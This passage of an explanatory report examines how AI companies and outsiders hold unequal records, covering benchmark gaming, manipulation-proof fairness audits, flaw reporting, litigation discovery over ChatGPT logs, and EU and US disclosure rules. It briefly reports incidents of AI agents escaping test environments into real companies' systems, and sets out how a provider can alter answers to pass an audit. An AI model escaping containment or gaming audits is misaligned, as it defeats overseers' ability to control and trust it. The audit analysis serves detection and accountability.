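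New votes can correct a lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that Arena users like best. LMArena considers that advantage legitimate because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is legitimate if Arena users want what other people want. The MMLU results suggest that a model can get better at pleasing Arena users without getting better at what other people want, though those results come from three small training runs.

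Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for instance to three. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena instead planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct for a score that was high by luck, but developers could still choose among many variants, and the public would not see the scores of those they rejected.

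### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI had a more direct view of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to measure what AI systems can do. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Their agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which it received only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

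Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained who owned the problems and who had access to them. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no comparable access.

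In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company would not train models on the material. Such an agreement does not by itself prevent a company from using the problems to choose between versions of a model, as developers did on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI denied that the data had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all.

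The holdout set lets Epoch detect only a large unfair advantage. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 15% of the other 50. That 10-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could well be chance. OpenAI could also, in principle, have its own mathematicians solve the holdout problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI, so solving 50 would be manageable for a large company.

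Keeping problems secret means fewer people can check them for errors. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. The revised set has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest.

### What can an auditor guarantee?

Several recent papers examine what an audit can establish when the company knows the questions and wants to pass without changing how it treats its customers. They mostly measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

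In the earlier example, the phone company's billing agent refunded 50% of one group of 400 disputes and 40% of the other. If the regulator tolerates a gap of 5 points, the company can pass by changing 20 refusals into refunds, at a cost of $1,200, and continue to treat everyone else as before. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule. The company must change at least

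(true gap − permitted gap) × (size of the smaller group)

answers. In an audit of 400 questions split evenly between two groups, it can hide one percentage point of excess unfairness by changing two answers.

An auditor can also check whether the answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define the auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor believes an honest company might use. They prove that a company that knows this set can always pass. At least one model in the set must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could have failed the company without asking it anything. The company can therefore give that model's answers.

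An auditor has a better chance of detecting manipulation with a private prior. The auditor collects cases with known correct answers, keeps those answers from the company, and becomes suspicious if the company gets too many wrong. A company that alters its answers to look fair will often make more errors. But if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, this check can't detect the manipulation, because the company can make its answers fairer without making them less accurate.

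Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea with US census data on employment and with photographs of celebrities. In many of the simulations, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the task was to recognise smiles, the gap they could hide fell to zero as the audit grew towards 5,000 questions. Smiles are easy to recognise, so an honest company's model makes few mistakes, and even a modest number of errors looks suspicious. In the three other settings, companies could still hide some unfairness in the largest audits.

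A company might instead answer the audit honestly and change its model afterwards, keeping only the answers it gave the auditor. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied this strategy in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* If the model is flexible enough to produce any combination of answers, the auditor learns nothing from one answer about the others. No method of choosing questions can then do better than picking them at random. Their experiments confirmed that models with more capacity to fit arbitrary data are harder to audit reliably. They hope this will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

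### Hiding the questions

The 2026 paper by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues proposes a way to keep a company from knowing which of its answers an auditor checks. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases, and the company records its answer to every one. The auditor then reads a random sample of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from a database's owner which entries are being looked up. The company must also send a digital fingerprint of the whole database at the start, so that it can't change its answers later.

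The company now has to alter answers throughout the pool, and it needs a safety margin in case the sample looks worse than the pool as a whole. To pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to change

(true gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

answers, where n and N are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the pool. Suppose the auditor samples 400 answers from a pool of 2,000, both evenly split, and the company wants to hide one point of excess unfairness with a 95% chance of passing. By this formula, 220 changes are enough, compared with two in an ordinary audit. The company may need fewer, because the formula gives a sufficient number and not the minimum. If each group gets a favourable decision about half the time, a standard sampling calculation puts the number at about 84.

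More changes make detection likelier if the auditor includes some check questions for which it already knows how the company treats ordinary customers. With k check questions, the probability of catching the company is

1 − (1 − q × share of answers changed)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check question. With five check questions and q = 0.8, an auditor would catch the two changes in the ordinary audit about 2% of the time and the 84 changes about 16% of the time.

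Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to data on credit-card defaults, criminal defendants and hate speech. Hiding the questions often about doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. It helped little with the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of cases and the auditor would probably miss the manipulation even with 50 check questions.

Secrecy does not stop the company from using a kinder model for the entire pool. Only the check questions can expose that, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the audit. Customers' saved transcripts could provide it, as long as the company does not know which customers have shared theirs.

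### Who learns from red-teaming?

Red-teamers usually want the developer to learn from their work, but those from outside the company seldom see what earlier testers found or what the developer did about it. Suppose a system has 50 faults, all equally easy to find, and five teams each find ten of them. If the teams work separately, they will find about 34 different faults, and about a third of their reports will be repeats. If each team could read the earlier reports and skip known faults, they could find all 50.

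A developer that receives every report can also estimate how many faults remain, which neither of two testing teams could do from its own list alone. If each team reports ten faults and two faults appear on both lists, the total is probably around 10 × 10 / 2, or 50. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Some repetition is useful. A fault that several teams find independently is probably easy to encounter, and one that reappears after a repair shows that the repair failed. Testers can recognise a failed repair only if they know the developer attempted one.

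Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a system that Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel, Percy Liang and others proposed that year for sharing information about flaws in AI systems. At the time, testers mostly either emailed a developer privately, with no sign of what happened next, or posted the flaw on social media. The group recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to keep a public list of known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Appel said that systems with similar training data or designs often share flaws, so a report about one company's model may also matter to its competitors.

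A year later, the follow-up *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found the same problems. Many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know that some of these systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and classified flaws in incompatible ways, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The study found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors. A tester who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each company separately.

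FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, would save testers much of the work of reporting. A tester fills in one form, with six required fields, and chooses which developers, security bodies and databases receive it. By default the system does not store the reports, and the researchers warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Testers would therefore see earlier findings only if the reports also went to a public database. FLARE-AI would not show whether a developer had fixed anything, which the proposed coordination centre was partly meant to do. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

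## How do people get the records when they challenge an AI system?

Testers who report a flaw seldom learn what the developer did about it. People who sue have more leverage, because a court can make a company hand over records through discovery. But most people who object to an automated decision never go to court. They depend on laws that let them see their own data, or on a regulator that can demand a company's files.

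### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a federal court in Manhattan is now hearing its case together with cases from other publishers and authors. In November 2026 the publishers, who claim rights to 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

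The publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models and of letting ChatGPT repeat them to users. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. To apply it, courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's output logs, which record what users asked and what ChatGPT answered. The publishers wanted 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step, but it then declined to hand over all of them. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang, who supervises discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations without details that could identify users (Wang, 2025). In December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld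 her orders on 5 January 2026.

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI would then have decided which conversations counted, and the publishers would not have seen what else people use ChatGPT for. Stein accepted that conversations unconnected with the publishers' articles could still be relevant, including to OpenAI's own fair use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least intrusive discovery possible.

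A random sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to measure all but very rare behaviour. If ChatGPT repeated a publisher's article in one conversation in a million, the sample would contain about 20 examples, with a standard error of about 4.5. A sample of 120 million would contain about 120 examples, with a standard error of about 11. The extra 100 million conversations would cut the uncertainty from 22% of the estimate to 9%.

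OpenAI (2025) objected to the orders in a brief to Stein, citing privacy and proportionality. The users in the sample had nothing to do with the lawsuit. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that Wang considered it sufficient protection that OpenAI would anonymise the logs and a protective order would restrict their use. Wang also pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in another case. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* rejects that comparison but confirms that the company complied with the orders, under access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

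### The Times's own AI logs

OpenAI and Microsoft also sought every prompt and answer from ChatExplorer, an internal Times tool that passes employees' prompts to OpenAI's models. Wang (2025) denied the request in *Opinion & Order Re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*.

The two companies argued that the logs would show journalists using the models in creative ways, and that the Times benefited from a technology it said was harming it. Wang replied that fair use concerns what OpenAI does with the Times's articles, not how the Times uses OpenAI's models. The logs could not show whether the public uses ChatGPT lawfully, because a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright. They also could not show whether readers treat ChatGPT as a substitute for the newspaper. The Times had already agreed to produce documents about its use of OpenAI's tools, and nobody disputed that its staff used them for ordinary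 work.

Wang added that the request would have been disproportionate even if the logs had been relevant. The Times said its lawyers would have to check more than 80,000 entries for confidential legal advice and journalists' sources. At one minute per entry, the review would take 1,333 hours and cost about $1 million at $750 an hour.

The main difference between the two requests was relevance, which Wang treated as enough to decide the matter. Volume alone cannot explain the different outcomes, since OpenAI had to produce 250 times as many records. By the same arithmetic, lawyers would need 333,000 hours and $250 million to read 20 million conversations, but OpenAI used software to remove the private details instead. Discovery gives each side the records that bear on a claim or a defence, even if the other side gets nothing comparable.

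### Prompts that lawyers can keep to themselves

People who sue an AI company usually test its product first, and the company wants to see those tests. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California case that later joined the Manhattan proceedings, a group of authors quoted ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence that OpenAI had trained on them. OpenAI asked for the other prompts the authors' lawyers had tried, including those that produced no useful answer.

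A magistrate judge granted the request in June 2024, but District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín largely reversed the decision in August. She reasoned that a lawyer's choice of questions for ChatGPT reveals the lawyer's thinking about the case, which American law protects as "work product". The plaintiffs had to disclose only the prompts behind the examples in their complaint.

OpenAI had a reasonable statistical argument for seeing the failed attempts. If a model repeats a protected passage once in 1,000 attempts, a lawyer who tries 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one example. That example proves the model can repeat the passage, but estimating how rarely it does so requires the full set of attempts. In the Times case, OpenAI argued that it was entitled to evidence of employees' failed attempts as well. Wang saw no reason to expect any in the logs of a tool that staff used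 for daily work.

The protection may also keep less from OpenAI than it seems to, because the lawyers' prompts passed through OpenAI's servers. The publishers say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its logs for the examples attached to the complaint. A company that finds the right account before its logs expire may be able to read the failed attempts there.

### Did OpenAI hide or delete evidence?

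The publishers had trouble getting records even when OpenAI agreed to provide them. They had to search its training data on computers that OpenAI supplied in a single room in San Francisco. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI answered that the Times had requested the change that caused the deletion, and that the Times only needed to run its searches again.

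In March 2026, Wang found that OpenAI's witness on its data systems had come to his deposition (questioning under oath) unprepared. She ordered the company to produce two further sets of ChatGPT logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports. With the first sample, that makes 108 million logs, close to the 120 million the publishers originally wanted. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the new logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, so they may show more copying than later conversations would.

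In July, the Times and the other publishers asked the court to impose sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They point out that OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it could not search its training data efficiently, and in May 2025 that it had no mechanism for searching large sets of output logs for specific content. They allege that the witness's second deposition, in April 2026, revealed that OpenAI had such tools and had already used them to look for the publishers' work. The public copy of the motion blacks out most of the testimony, so outsiders cannot check how clearly it supports the allegation.

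The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and compressed tens of billions more into a form that nobody could search. They say the deletions continued after Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve its logs. As a result, more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample of 20 million had disappeared before OpenAI handed it over. OpenAI replaced them with others, and replaced a further 731,402 because of a processing error. By the publishers' count, substitutes made up about a tenth of the sample.

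The effect of the missing conversations depends on how typical they were. If they were twice as likely as the rest to repeat the publishers' articles, the sample would understate the true rate by about 9%. If they were ten times as likely, it would understate the rate by nearly half. A larger sample of the surviving logs would have the same bias. People who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall might well delete their chats more often than others, but nobody can measure that from the chats that remain.

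The first version of the sample was also hard to use because OpenAI had run an AI tool that made 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand for each of the 15.4 million logs that Wang mentioned at a hearing. She called the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026.

The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work, and to tell the jury so. MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* reports that Steven Lieberman, who represents the New York Daily News, accused OpenAI of two years of misrepresentations. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history,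 according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI had earlier told the court that the 78 million conversations came from the same source as the sample and were not new evidence. Public reports up to early December mention no ruling on the motion.

The court's response to the missing logs may depend largely on why they were lost. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. Otherwise, the judge can only repair the harm the loss caused. Users had chosen to delete some of the deleted chats or had marked them as temporary, and OpenAI argued publicly that it should honour those choices. That explanation is weaker for conversations it deleted after the court ordered it to keep them.

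The publishers' side has also had problems with its evidence. The Times lost about five months of its ChatExplorer logs because an employee misunderstood how long the system kept them. OpenAI calls this secret deletion of evidence, but Wang described the loss as inadvertent and imposed no penalty because the logs were irrelevant. In October 2026 the publishers' side withdrew a study after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing it.

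### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

The publishers can use OpenAI's logs only for their lawsuit. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the dispute was about whether the public could read the logs too. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company in California.

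OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 3 December 2026. Americans have a long-standing right to see court records, so a party that wants secrecy must give specific and compelling reasons. Corley found a request to seal everything particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations.

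OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the logs sealed, but Corley noted that nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the request, and that the provincial government opposed secrecy. OpenAI also cited the continuing police investigation, although the police had not asked for this. Its third argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic communications. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT.

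The plaintiffs themselves wanted some passages withheld. Corley agreed to redact tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for filing those passages under seal. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley saw ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as a central issue in the case. The remaining conversations are due for release on 8 December.

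The privacy interests here are very different from those in the New York case. The user has died, and the people she harmed want the conversations public. The 20 million conversations in New York belong to people who had no part in the dispute, which is a good reason to anonymise them and limit who can read them. But public release, unlike a protective order, lets independent testers read the conversations, check whether ChatGPT still responds in the same way and tell others what they find.

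### Risk scores and secret formulas

The customer with the disputed $60 phone charge will not sue to get the company's transcripts, because $60 buys less than five minutes of a lawyer's time at the $750 an hour that Wang assumed. Eric Loomis had far more at stake, and he still could not find out how a program had scored him.

Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The report rated him a high risk, and the judge cited the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's developer, Northpointe, treated its formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy.

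In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that COMPAS had used his own answers and public records, which he could check for errors, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court ruled that judges could not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to include warnings that the formula was secret, that the score came from data about groups and that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

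Loomis could therefore check his individual record but not the population record behind the score, or the weight that COMPAS gave to each fact. Errors in the population record or the weights would affect everyone the program scored, and no defendant could find them in his own file. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, and compared the scores with later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

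Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, because if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both will usually produce false alarms more often in the group with the higher rate. The journalists never saw the formula, but they were able to start this debate with the scores and outcomes, which Loomis could not have done with his report.

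In 2017, a federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy. Houston's school district used a private company's secret program to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their ratings and allowed their claim to go to trial. The district then settled. The judge reasoned that a public body should stop basing such decisions on scores it cannot explain, but he did not think the company should have to reveal its formula.

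### The right to an explanation in Europe

People in the European Union can ask a company directly for a copy of the data it holds about them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Someone subject to certain fully automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, found the customer's finances too weak. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in terms the customer could understand, which personal data it had used and how. It could not simply hand over a complex formula, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

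The customer might learn from such an explanation that the firm would have approved the contract if she had made two fewer late payments. She could then check whether the payments were late and decide whether to contest the score. But a firm may have good reason to worry about giving out many such explanations. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of ten facts, and applicants pass if it reaches a cut-off. If ten people each learn a set of facts that would give a score exactly at the cut-off, they can usually combine them into ten equations and solve for the weights. Competitors could then copy the formula, and applicants could learn which facts are worth falsifying.

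The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. Like GPT-4.1 in Yang and Nyarko's negotiations, the court or authority is a neutral party that reads both records, but it also has legal power over the result.

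The right covers only a person's own data. A European phone customer could use it to see her file and perhaps learn why the company's agent refused her. She could not use it to get the transcripts of other customers' disputes, which she would need to find out whether the agent treats her differently or usually grants a request when a customer asks again.

### Logs, platform workers and faulty products

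The EU's AI Act will require more records of what the systems themselves do. High-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must log events automatically. The developer and the deployer must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. A person harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the act does not give them a general right to read the logs.

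An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the act's requirements for high-risk systems, including these duties, until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the National Law Review reported that month. Until these duties apply, someone who fails an automated credit check must rely mostly on the GDPR. Using an agent to handle phone refunds is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, so the customer would gain little from these duties even after they apply.

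Delivery riders and taxi drivers who find work through apps should get stronger rights sooner. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data those systems use and how much weight they give the main factors. If a platform suspends a worker's account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a human review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

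The directive also addresses the gap that Loomis faced. Workers' representatives can receive information about the systems too, and may bring in an expert to help them understand it. Someone who represents hundreds of couriers can compare their cases and notice a pattern that no single courier would see. The directive also limits the platforms' own records by banning them from collecting data on workers' private conversations or emotional state.

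Claimants in the EU may soon have an advantage in court when a manufacturer withholds records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case for compensation, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to disprove this. Unlike the American rule on lost data, the presumption does not require the claimant to prove why the manufacturer withheld the evidence. The directive covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an unfair refusal to refund $60.

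### What regulators can demand

A regulator can ask for records that no individual has a right to see, without having suffered any harm itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, obtain access to a model, including its source code, and fine a developer for giving it misleading information. These powers cover black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, which is much more than the safety frameworks that some US states make developers publish provide.

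The first serious use of these powers may concern the incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and entered real companies' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. It planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. METR gained access to Anthropic's transcripts by agreement, but the Commission would not need the company's consent. Some lawyers argue that the tests are outside the Commission's reach because the act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could demand records of a model once it is on sale, but not records of its most worrying behaviour before release.

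The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no comparable law on AI models and is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Because the FTC must connect its questions to consumer protection, it can most easily ask whether a company's records match what the company told customers.

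Neither regulator normally publishes what it collects, because both have duties of confidentiality. A regulator can correct a company's account or punish the company, but users and outside researchers may learn only what the regulator concluded.

### Who saw the Copenhagen team's conversations?

Outsiders can establish little without such powers, as a dispute over a scientific discovery shows. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

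Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

If the Copenhagen researchers kept their conversations, they can show what they typed and when, but not what happened to the conversations afterwards. An outsider would need to search the training data to check whether the finding reached the model through training, and would need Anthropic's logs of who opened which files to check whether the company's biologists read the conversations. The transcripts of the 950 agents and the instructions people gave them could show whether someone steered the search towards the enzyme. Anthropic holds all three kinds of record. A coincidence is also possible, since two groups that search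 the same public databases can find the same thing.

ChatGPT users face the same difficulty. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two of them filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A user can save a whole conversation and still have no record of who else has read it. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can ask OpenAI for that record. The Copenhagen researchers cannot do this unless they sue or a regulator takes up the matter. In Europe they could use the GDPR to ask Anthropic for the personal data it holds about them and for details of who has received it, but the Court of Justice held in 2023 that this right does not generally cover the names of a company's own employees who looked at the data.

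## Which disclosure rules would bring the sides closer to parity?

Anthropic could answer many of the Copenhagen researchers' questions by publishing its logs. It has a reason to publish them if they support its account, and if it keeps them private, outsiders may suspect that they don't. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this pressure can make every company disclose what it knows, even when no law requires it. Their argument depends on conditions that AI companies and their customers often fail to meet.

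### When companies disclose without a rule

Suppose the quality of companies' AI agents is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each company has a record that proves its own agent's quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers expect 0.5 from everyone, so every company above 0.5 does better by publishing its record. Buyers then expect only 0.25 from the rest, so the companies between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst company has nothing to gain from publishing.

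A cost of disclosure stops the process early. Suppose that publishing costs 0.2, for redaction, legal review or lost secrets, and that every company below some cut-off t stays silent. Buyers expect t/2 from a silent company. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so

t − 0.2 = t/2

which gives t = 0.4. Every company below 0.4 stays silent, and buyers value each of them at 0.2. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so halving the cost would halve the number of silent companies. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

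Unravelling also stops early if buyers doubt that a record exists. Suppose publishing is free but only a share p of companies has a record, for reasons unrelated to quality. A silent company may be hiding a bad record or may have none at all, and the cut-off solves

p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

If half the companies have a record, about 41% of those companies don't publish it. If 95% have one, only about 18% of those companies withhold it. A law that required companies to keep records, but not to publish them, would therefore lead more companies to publish.

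Buyers must also be able to verify what a company publishes, because otherwise the worst company can claim a quality of 1 as easily as the best. Even genuine records can mislead if the company chooses which ones to publish. A company with 1,000 transcripts could publish its best five, and a buyer who confirmed that all five were authentic would learn little about the other 995.

A company is under no pressure to publish its records, even verified ones, if its customers don't notice that the records are missing. The phone customer probably chose her company for its price or coverage, so the company loses little by keeping its billing disputes private. AI developers face more scrutiny, and they have disclosed more. In *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, the state legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them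 reported enough to protect the public.

Rules can require disclosure directly, or they can make it cheaper, easier to verify or harder to avoid. The table lists eight kinds.

| Rule | Effect on who holds records | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish transcripts | Anyone can study the system's past behaviour | Redaction, and tests that lose their value | Developers, and users whose chats appear |
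| Freeze a version and give testers advance access | Testers study the system that people will face | Slower releases and repairs | Developers |
| Give independent auditors confidential access | Auditors see internal records | Fees and staff time | Developers |
| Provide secure or privacy-preserving access | Each side can run checks without seeing the other's secrets | Immature technology | Auditors who need to explore freely |
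| Keep logs and report incidents | Evidence survives until someone needs it | Storage, and more data to leak | Privacy advocates, developers |
| Protect testers from retaliation | Testers can build their own records | Cover for some bad actors | Developers |
| Show people their own profiles | A person sees her individual record | Identity checks, and scores that people can game | Businesses that score people |
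| Limit what the AI side keeps or uses | The stronger side has less | Less personal service, less evidence | Retailers, data brokers |

### Publishing transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues want test logs to be released by default whenever a developer releases a model, with restricted access where necessary. Some public leaderboards for AI agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs along with scores. The logs need to include the agent's instructions, because without them someone reading a transcript of a refused refund could not tell whether the agent had followed company policy.

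Privacy is the main objection to publishing conversations with real customers. The customers never agreed to publication, and removing their names may not hide them. A neighbour who knows that someone disputed a $60 charge in the week her father died could recognise her from those two facts. The best reply is that outsiders can learn most of what they need without such conversations. A company could run simulated customers through the same agent, as the airline test does, and publish the results without revealing anyone's private life. It could also let researchers read a redacted sample of real disputes, under a duty of confidentiality, to check whether real customers get the same treatment as simulated ones.

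Transcripts of tests contain little private information, but publishing them can ruin tests that took experts months to write, because the answers may end up in developers' training data. A developer can reduce this problem by giving independent evaluators access first and publishing the transcripts after it has retired the test. Kirgis and colleagues recommend restricted access of this kind, together with a public register of known faults in each test. But fewer people can then look for errors while the test is in use, when errors do the most harm.

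The phone customer would need much less than a full archive. An independent body could take a random sample of 300 disputes and estimate a refund rate of 50% to within about 6 percentage points. It could also report separately on customers who asked twice. But if the report showed that most second requests succeed, more customers would ask again and the company might start refusing those requests, so she would benefit most if she were among the first to read it.

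### Advance access to a fixed version

Kramnik's 2006 match showed that a developer can freeze a program if both sides accept the terms and an arbiter can check them. Freezing a commercial AI system is harder. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can change a system's instructions, filters, tools or the rules for which model answers a request, all without changing the model itself. They call this configuration drift. If a freeze covers only the model, testers' records of the system could still become out of date.

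Advance access also takes time. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that major new models were appearing about every 110 days. At that pace, four weeks of testing would take up a quarter of the time between releases. A strict freeze would also prevent a developer from repairing a dangerous fault until the testers had finished.

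Brundage and colleagues suggest allowing the system to change but having the audit's conclusions expire. A certificate would list the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depended on. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor had reviewed the change. There is no agreed definition of a material change yet, and some changes in behaviour are gradual.

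### Four levels of assurance

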